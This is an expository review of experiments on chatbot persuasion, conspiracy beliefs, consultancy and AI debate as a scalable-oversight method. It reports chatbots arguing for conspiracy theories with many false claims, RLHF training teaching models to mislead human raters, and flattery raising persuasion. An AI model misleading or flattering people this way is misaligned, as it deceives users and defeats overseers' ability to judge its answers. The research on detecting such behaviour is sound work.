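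In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, such as ones against facial recognition or for changing the voting system. Participants had to enter their name and email address to sign. In the second experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

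Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how much new information they had learned. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. The strategies that left people feeling they had learned more also increased support for the petition more (r = 0.85), but they did not increase signing more (r = −0.16). Both correlations were almost the same in the first experiment.

Each of these correlations compares the average results of whole groups, not individuals. The following invented example has two strategies with two participants each:

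| Strategy | Participant | Said they learned (0–100) | Rise in support for the petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Nadia | 90 | 1 |
| Facts | Felix | 70 | 3 |
| *Average for facts* | | 80 | 2 |
| Stories | Ines | 50 | 0 |
| Stories | Jonah | 30 | 2 |
| *Average for stories* | | 40 | 1 |

The strategy with more reported learning also produced the larger average rise in support. But within each strategy, the person who reported learning more changed their view less. So a correlation of 0.85 between strategy averages doesn't show that the people who felt they had learned most were the ones who changed their minds.

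The correlation of −0.16 is also very uncertain because it comes from only eight averages. A true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.6 would be compatible with it. There was also little variation to predict, since the strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points.

When the strategies were compared directly, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective way to get people to sign it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. People who already agree may need encouragement to act more than they need another reason to agree.

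Nobody tested what the participants had learned. People may feel well informed after being given many figures even if they couldn't explain how any of those figures supports the petition, much as people overrate their understanding of a policy until they try to explain it. Some of the new information may also have been false.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories

The best evidence that people respond to a chatbot's reasons, and not just to its manner or reputation, comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss a theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their own reasons with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because influential accounts hold that such beliefs meet psychological needs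 and so resist evidence. But the chatbot was also polite, fluent and apparently neutral, and any of these qualities might explain the drop.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They analysed results from 1,290 Americans, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table leaves out two versions that changed only how the researchers measured belief and made no clear difference.

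| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The chatbot informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot gives shorter replies | 13.8 |
| The researchers say beforehand that it will try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The chatbot tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

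Only the last change, removing evidence, made a clear difference. The chatbot still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think about the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect. So warning people that the chatbot would try to change their minds might have weakened the effect somewhat without the experiment detecting it. Because the last version removed reasoning along with the facts, it shows that the two together matter a great deal, but not whether people followed the reasoning or were impressed by the facts.

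Participants whose belief had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what they had found persuasive, and most often mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. A language model coded 584 of these answers, but only for whether they mentioned such things. An answer like "It gave me solid evidence", which Petra could have written, would count. Rescoring the answers for whether they state a piece of evidence and explain why it counts against the theory could provide a rough test of reconstruction.

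A second experiment, with 903 people, used the newer GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory, by 11.8 after a single tailored message and by 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. After adjustment for starting belief, the message had about 79% of the effect of the conversation. In the political experiments, the figure was about 70%, but those messages usually weren't tailored to the individual reader. Evidently, a chatbot can change people's minds without giving them a chance to ask questions, although they may need that chance to understand a difficult argument.

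### Changing what people think of the source

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants. Conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. If people were deferring to AI, they should have changed their minds less when they thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it.

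These results make it unlikely that the effect depends on a special deference to machines. They don't rule out deference in general, because people also tend to believe experts. A stricter test would attribute the same words to a source with no particular credibility.

Across three experiments with 2,594 people, *Just the Facts* found that the chatbot's effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a 7-point scale. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group.

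Chatbots lose more influence in experiments that attack their credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots corrected misconceptions less effectively when people had heard that the models were politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also reduced persuasion. A warning about bias gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot's facts, whereas knowing that it is meant to persuade them may not.

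Someone who reacts to such a warning may still have understood the argument. Even Ruth took one of the engineer's premises on trust, and she could sensibly doubt it if she learned that the engineer was biased. A chatbot's user usually can't check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation, so even one who follows every step has to take most of the premises on trust.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

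If people were good at judging the evidence, a chatbot should find it harder to argue for a conspiracy theory than against one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. These are the results of the first three experiments, all with versions of GPT-4o:

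| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Instructed to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against. However, very large drops in belief were more common than very large rises. Belief fell by 40 points or more in 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory, and rose by that much in 7% of those who heard arguments for one.

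The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, partly because the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it argued for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect. This is some evidence that what the chatbot can truthfully say affects how far it can persuade people.

Accurate claims can still mislead. In the first two experiments, belief in a conspiracy rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations where the arguments for it were most accurate. In an invented example, a chatbot opposing the lower limit on Mill Road might say that collisions on Elm Street rose in the year after its limit fell to 20. That could be true, but it wouldn't show that the lower limit caused the rise if a nearby closure had doubled traffic on Elm Street. A fact-checker would pass the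 claim, but a reader who understood the argument would ask what else had changed. A broken-step item tests whether readers notice this kind of gap.

After a chatbot argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People may have recognised the better evidence, or they may have believed whichever chatbot spoke last.

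The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for them, and belief fell. Together with *Just the Facts*, these experiments give good reason to think that people respond to what looks like evidence, but much less reason to think that they can tell whether it supports the conclusion.

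### Testing knowledge after people use a chatbot

Some researchers test what people know after using a chatbot, though usually one that isn't trying to persuade them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no help in learning about crime rates and vaccine safety. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot or a digital guide to the state's November 2024 referendums. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 people, on how deeply people learn about a topic.

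| Study | Measure | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Belief in true and false statements | Improved as much as with a search engine |
| Taylor and Richey | Learning, confidence and comprehension | Learning and confidence much as with Google, but better comprehension |
| Ash and colleagues | In-depth questions about the referendums | Better answers and less overconfidence than with the guide |
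| *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* | Advice written for a friend, among other measures | Shallower knowledge than with web search |

The results seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, participants in the first study rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. The study treated more agreement with true statements and less with false ones as better knowledge. Its result held even when the chatbot was told to be more persuasive, which is reassuring about accuracy. But the measure mixes knowledge with acceptance, as the survey question about human evolution did. Someone who believed a true statement only because the chatbot said it would score as well as someone who could explain the evidence.

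In-depth questions are more demanding, but the California voters used the chatbot or the guide to answer them, so the chatbot users may have answered better partly because the chatbot made information easier to find. Asking similar questions after taking the chatbot away would show what they had understood.

Asking people to write advice comes closest to testing reconstruction, because they have to decide what matters and put it in their own words. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, rated advice from chatbot users as less helpful and less informative than advice from web searchers. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* adds that in some of the tests both groups had the same facts, so the difference can't have come only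 from what they read. The proposed explanation is that web searchers have to find and combine the information themselves, while a chatbot does this for its users. Still, readers can find advice helpful when its reasoning is poor, so these ratings don't directly test understanding either.

How people use a chatbot may matter as much as whether they use one. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 political conversations between 152 people and a chatbot that acted as a tutor and avoided giving final answers. Participants answered knowledge questions and rated their confidence before and after each conversation. People became more confident when the chatbot explained more, and signs of reflection in their messages accounted for only part of this increase. More explanation was linked to greater knowledge only indirectly, through people's own mental effort,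 which the researchers estimated from words about causes, insight and uncertainty.

Furniturewala and colleagues did not assign people to think harder, so those who wrote thoughtful messages may already have been better learners. But if the pattern is right, a chatbot that gives many explanations could make someone like Petra more confident without teaching her much, and a researcher who recorded only her confidence would not notice.

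## One adviser arguing for a right or a wrong answer

People disagree about how Britain should elect its parliament, and there is no agreed right answer. When a chatbot changes opinions on a question like that, researchers can't say whether it has moved people towards the truth. They can if they ask something with a known answer, such as whether a helium balloon inside a car moves forwards or backwards when the car speeds up. (It moves forwards.) They tell an adviser which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and record how often people end up choosing it. The *truth advantage* is the difference between the two success rates:

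truth advantage = success rate for true answers − success rate for false answers

Suppose Hannah and Victor each advise 200 people, arguing for the right answer with 100 of them and for the wrong answer with the other 100. Each person starts with the opposite answer to the one their adviser argues for.

| Adviser | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when the adviser was wrong | Persuaded overall | Truth advantage |
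|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% | 40 points |
| Victor | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0 points |

A study that recorded only changes of mind would find Hannah and Victor equally persuasive. But Hannah's audience accepted her answer twice as often when she was right as when she was wrong, while Victor's audience accepted his equally often either way. The numbers don't show how Hannah's audience told her right answers from her wrong ones. Her listeners may have understood her reasoning, or they may have noticed a sign that she was lying, such as blushing.

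### Consultancy

AI researchers use a version of this set-up called *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues to a judge for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge then chooses. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used it as a baseline for debательs. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The consultant had read the story and was equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. Consultants could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and judges could ask questions until they were ready to decide. The judges chose the right answer 74% of the time.

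Because of the even chance, the judges' accuracy also gives the truth advantage. A judge is correct after following a consultant who is right or rejecting one who is wrong, so:

accuracy = ½ × (success rate for true answers) + ½ × (1 − success rate for false answers) = ½ + ½ × (truth advantage)

An accuracy of 74% therefore means a truth advantage of 48 points. The stories were fiction, so the judges could hardly have known the answers beforehand, and the advantage must have come from what the consultants wrote and quoted.

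Accuracy is harder to interpret when the consultant's side depends on what the judge already thinks. In the COVID-19 consultancies reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy among judges with mainstream scientific views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their first answer. These judges' first answers were right about two-thirds of the time, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually arguing for the wrong answer. The same drop would occur if true and false arguments each persuaded about 42% of the judges who heard them, or if true arguments persuaded 67% and false ones 55%.

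Consultants who defend wrong answers stand in for AI systems that sound more reliable than they are. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training a model on human feedback could raise people's approval of its answers without making the answers more correct.

A judge's choice doesn't reveal the reason for it, so researchers sometimes examine the mistakes. Human judges chose wrongly in 22% of the consultancies in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The researchers attributed 14 of these errors to judges who went along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence, and 74 to judges who couldn't get the key evidence out of the consultant. These counts may understate how common blind trust is, because an analysis of errors leaves out judges who blindly trusted a consultant who happened to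 be right.

Judges' questions may reveal more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs judges to probe the parts of the consultant's reasoning that seem flawed. A marker could check whether the judge finds the step that is actually wrong.

### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often an adviser had been right in earlier conversations. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The first four conversations established how often the adviser was right. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the person's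 original answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students did the same but got no such feedback. Both experiments ended with a question the student felt unsure about. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser's last answer was always wrong. In the fourth, 263 American adults got feedback and took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant.

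The table shows how often the adviser succeeded in the final conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Earlier advice all right | Earlier advice half right | Earlier advice all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
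| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

When students in the third experiment received feedback, 67% followed the model that had been right, compared with 21% for the model that had been wrong. Trusting an adviser who has been right four times in a row is sensible, but here it led two-thirds of the students to give up a correct answer. On average, students had been 95% confident in those answers. Students who could find the weak step in the model's argument would have had a reason to keep their answer despite the model's record.

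Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of students and one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, students reported that the model that was always right had made fewer mistakes than the one that was always wrong, yet they followed the two equally often.

### A bare answer compared with a conversation

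Half the students in the third experiment saw *static hints* instead of having conversations. Each hint was a single message in which "the LLM Assistant" named one answer as correct and gave no reasons. Apart from the few who would have changed their minds anyway, students who switched answers after a hint were deferring to the assistant, because they had no argument to assess.

On the final question, hints persuaded 17% of students and conversations persuaded 42%. A bare assertion can therefore account for part of a conversation's effect, but the other 25 percentage points must depend on something that happened in the conversation. The adviser's record mattered for hints too. With feedback, 25% of students followed a hint from an assistant that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an assistant that had always been wrong.

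This result doesn't show that the extra students understood an argument. Every final answer in this experiment was wrong, so the conversations persuaded an additional quarter of the students of something false. Some may have followed the reasoning but trusted a false fact in it. Others may have missed a bad step, or assumed that anyone who answered their questions so fluently must know the subject. Across the experiments, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the model flattered the person in its first message. Flattery is not evidence for a claim about balloons, but it may not have caused the success either, because Jones and colleagues did not assign it at random.

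Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, made a similar comparison using short explanations written by GPT-3, a much older model. People rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). When an AI system labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the label than when it did. This is some evidence that people noticed whether the reasons supported the conclusion, although the effect was not reliable for true headlines.

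People may also respond to being given reasons, whatever the reasons are. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that an explanation can raise trust in an AI system even when its content is random. A third group could therefore read a message that is as long and fluent as the adviser's but gives irrelevant reasons. This would test whether the content of the argument explains the extra 25 points.

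### Warning people about the adviser

Researchers can also test for deference by giving people a reason to trust the adviser less without changing how it argues. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* did this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before discussing politics with a chatbot, some participants read a warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present it selectively. The warnings reduced attitude change by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference, and general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

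*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that forewarning can also prompt people to argue back. Someone who reads the warning may change their mind less because they examined the chatbot's argument more carefully, understood it better and found a gap in it, or because they stopped listening. The warning's effect therefore doesn't show that about half the chatbot's influence came from people taking its word for things. The results for general trust don't show this either, since a person can trust AI in general and still doubt this chatbot on this subject.

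The experiments also can't show whether the warning made people better judges of arguments, because the political questions had no right answers. With known answers, a study could find out. In this invented example, both kinds of warning reduce average persuasion from 75% to 40%:

| | Persuaded of a true answer | Persuaded of a false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
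| Warning makes people doubt everything | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Warning makes people more discerning | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

Warnings don't always have much effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested chatbots that helped people choose an e-book while promoting a random fifth of the catalogue. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% of people picked a promoted book. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did, which was not a significant drop. People may still have been deferring to the chatbot, because many failed to identify the promoted books afterwards even with the labels, so the warning may not have registered.

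### Where a truth advantage can come from

An adviser who is always right has a good record as well as true answers, so the effect of the record is hard to separate from the effect of the truth. To estimate the truth advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled only first and final conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the person and the adviser's record did not indicate whether the current answer was right.

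| Adviser | Conversations | Success for true answers | Success for false answers | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 677 | 81% | 71% | 10 points |
| Human | 178 | 59% | 34% | 25 points |

Comparing the two rows is not fair, because many of the AI conversations were about questions people felt unsure of, and the human ones mostly weren't. In the final conversations of the fourth experiment, where both kinds of adviser faced confident people, the truth advantage was 15 points for GPT-5 and 32 points for humans. That difference could be due to chance.

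The AI advisers' estimated truth advantage grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 point among those who were 50% confident in their first answer to about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. The increase came mainly from people who had started with the right answer. The chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. For people who had started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

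People who were confident in the right answer may have known something that exposed a flaw in the adviser's argument, or they may have just remembered the answer. The questions included famous puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors. Someone who remembers "switch" can resist a bad argument without being able to say what is wrong with it.

Background knowledge can inflate a truth advantage even more when a study counts everyone who ends up with the adviser's answer, including those who would have chosen it anyway. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) counted answers this way in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which used a quiz with two possible answers to each question. People chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% when it argued for the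 wrong one, a gap of 42.9 points. For human advisers the gap was 49.8 points. But people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so an adviser who said nothing would have been counted as succeeding 70.2% of the time when assigned the right answer and 29.8% when assigned the wrong one, a gap of 40.4 points. Claude did change people's answers, making them more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one, but the size of the gap is weak evidence that people could tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

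Methods for helping people check AI systems can also look more effective than they are when the evaluators know things the models don't. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic research on such methods and found that this knowledge probably explained part of the evaluators' success.

People can also pick up on signs that an adviser is insincere. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers answered the questions themselves before learning which side to argue. In the final conversations, advisers arguing against their own first answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. For those arguing for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. People defending an answer they thought was wrong may have sounded half-hearted, which a listener could notice without following the argument. The 26%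 could also reflect easier questions, since the adviser and the listener in those conversations had both started with the right answer.

AI advisers sometimes conceded that the answer they were defending was wrong. This happened in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in only 1 of 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. Nearly half the concessions were about one puzzle, which asks when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. Excluding the conversations that ended in a concession reduces the AI truth advantage from 10 points to 8. The 8-point figure may be too low, because some models probably conceded to people who understood the puzzle well enough to refute their arguments.

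People can reach the right answer through a bad argument. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer. One claimed that helium makes the balloon "defy gravity". A listener who believed this and chose the right answer would add to the truth advantage while misunderstanding why the balloon moves forwards.

Jones and colleagues asked people to give a reason with each new answer, and a marker could score those reasons for reconstruction. A transfer question, such as when the jar in the sourdough puzzle was a quarter full, would be harder to pass by luck. People who understand the doubling will say day 8, while those who only picked up "day 9" from the adviser will have to guess.

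## Human judges of debates

When a single consultant argues for a wrong answer, the judge has to find the weak step in the argument without help, often in a subject the consultant knows far better. In a *debate*, a second adviser argues to the same judge for the opposing answer and can point out the weak step.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. AI safety researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if the raters can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the training rewards both. Suppose an AI system tells the council that a lower speed limit on Mill Road would prevent two deaths in ten years. No councillor can check the calculation, but if an opposing system replies that the estimate assumes every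 driver will obey the sign, the councillors can ask both systems for evidence about that assumption. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

The councillors might then pick the right side because they understood the objection, or because one system sounded more confident. Most experiments on debate record which side the judge picks and how confident the judge is.

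### Debates about a story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had two possible answers, and workers had 90 seconds to look through the story. In one version, workers also saw excerpts that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and in another they saw both the excerpts and the writers' arguments. The excerpts made workers more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues also found, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), that rebuttals did not help. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals, differences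 that could easily be due to chance.

These judges could search the story themselves, so the writers had only a small advantage over them. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then chose either to stop or to hear more for a small penalty. Judges of debates were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

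The judges depended on the debaters, as their mistakes show. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the debater arguing for the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

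*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a later paper by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, found that debates between AI systems did help judges. Human judges who had not read the story were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model preferred. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were more persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that an AI adviser's truth advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. That may be right for a single adviser, but the advantage seems to grow instead when the adviser faces an equally persuasive opponent, at least for questions about a hidden text.

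A judge can answer a question about a text correctly without following much of the argument, because a genuine quotation from the text may settle it. Michael and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions that need more than a sentence or two of context. Khan and colleagues had candidate judges explain their verdicts during training, and chose 21 of the 30 partly by the quality of those explanations. If they had also scored an explanation of every verdict in the main experiment, they could have measured how well judges reconstructed the arguments as well as how accurate their verdicts were.

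Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate helps less when the judge can see the text, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge. The results with excerpts from 2022 fit this. Elasky and colleagues therefore used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One AI model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five sets of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges tended to summarise its objections as testimony without checking them, much as Petra relied on the engineer's word. Researchers could look for the same difference in what human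 judges write.

### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose COVID-19 as the subject because many people have firm opinions about it, which they can't have about a story they have never read. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream scientific views and 34 who were sceptics. The judges assessed claims before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

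| Judges | Debate: correct before | Debate: correct after | Consultancy: correct before | Consultancy: correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate was reliably better than consultancy only for mainstream judges.

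Much of that advantage came from judges keeping correct answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. A judge who couldn't follow either debater might keep their first answer, which would reduce harmful switches without any understanding. But that would not raise accuracy, and mainstream judges switched from wrong to right in about 15% of debates, so they were evidently responding to something that distinguished true claims from false ones. Each judge also wrote a justification for the final verdict, and marking these for reconstruction would help to show what the judges were responding to.

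In these experiments, a judge who always agreed with a consultant would be right half the time. Chatbots in ordinary use are right more often, so agreeing with them is a better strategy, and their errors are harder to notice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that the model they were assessing was correct most of the time but not always; it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

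An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Judges | Correct when the model is right (75% of questions) | Correct when the model is wrong (25%) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not read both arguments | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| Read both arguments | 88% | 40% | 76% |
| Always agree with the model | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The judges in the second row catch twice as many of the model's errors as the judges in the first row, but they also reject more of its correct answers. The judge in the last row reads nothing and is almost as accurate overall as either group. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor sign of understanding when the model is usually right, and researchers should report results separately for its right and wrong answers.

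In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research a model's answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, would produce this result. People may search for evidence that the model is right and stop when they find some. A debate with assigned sides avoids part of the problem, because the judge doesn't know which answer the AI would have given by itself.

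### Questioning judges about something else

A judge who answers the debated question correctly may only be repeating one of the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked some judges about a matter the debaters had not argued about, which comes closer to testing transfer.

They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general belief, then a true and a false statement on each of ten subtopics. The false statements fit the false general belief, as in this example:

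| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| General belief | Humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. | Humans have not managed to build reliable ones. |
| US policy in the 1970s | A ban on supersonic passenger flights held back an existing market. | The government funded early research, then decided that such flights were not viable. |
| An accident in 2000 | It involved a commercial flight. | It involved a test flight. |

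Participants said which general belief they held, and Carro and colleagues kept the numbers on each side roughly equal. The participants then chose between the two statements on one subtopic, rated their confidence, and read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, some answered the same question again and others answered one about a different subtopic. A separate group talked to a consultant.

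| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same subtopic | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, different subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Consultancy, same subtopic | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

Accuracy on the debated subtopic rose significantly. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched answers, compared with 4 of the 38 who had been right. The group had started below 50%, so a few people guessing again could account for some of the rise, but with guessing alone the two groups should have switched about equally often. After a consultancy, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switched, as did 18 of the 41 who had been right. The debates evidently helped people choose the true statement, while the consultants mostly made them more confident.

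Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to the other subtopics, because accuracy there was almost the same as on the debated ones. The experiment does not establish this. The 58.4% represents 52 people out of 89, and if all 89 had guessed by tossing a coin, a result at least that far from half, in either direction, would occur about one time in seven. The lack of a detectable difference between the two results is also weak evidence that they are similar, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. Accuracy on the other subtopics could have been anywhere from 15 points higher than on the debated ones to 13 points lower, and the lower figure would be about 44%, worse than guessing.

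The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% is also weak evidence, because people answered one question before the debate and a different one afterwards, and the later questions may have been easier. A control group that answered the later questions without reading a debate could have tested this.

Even a clear improvement might not come from understanding an argument. Carro and colleagues told each debater to argue in line with the general belief on its side. In the debate about American policy, one debater mentioned that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976. A reader who takes this on trust learns that supersonic airliners existed, and can then guess that the accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight without following any of the argument about American policy.

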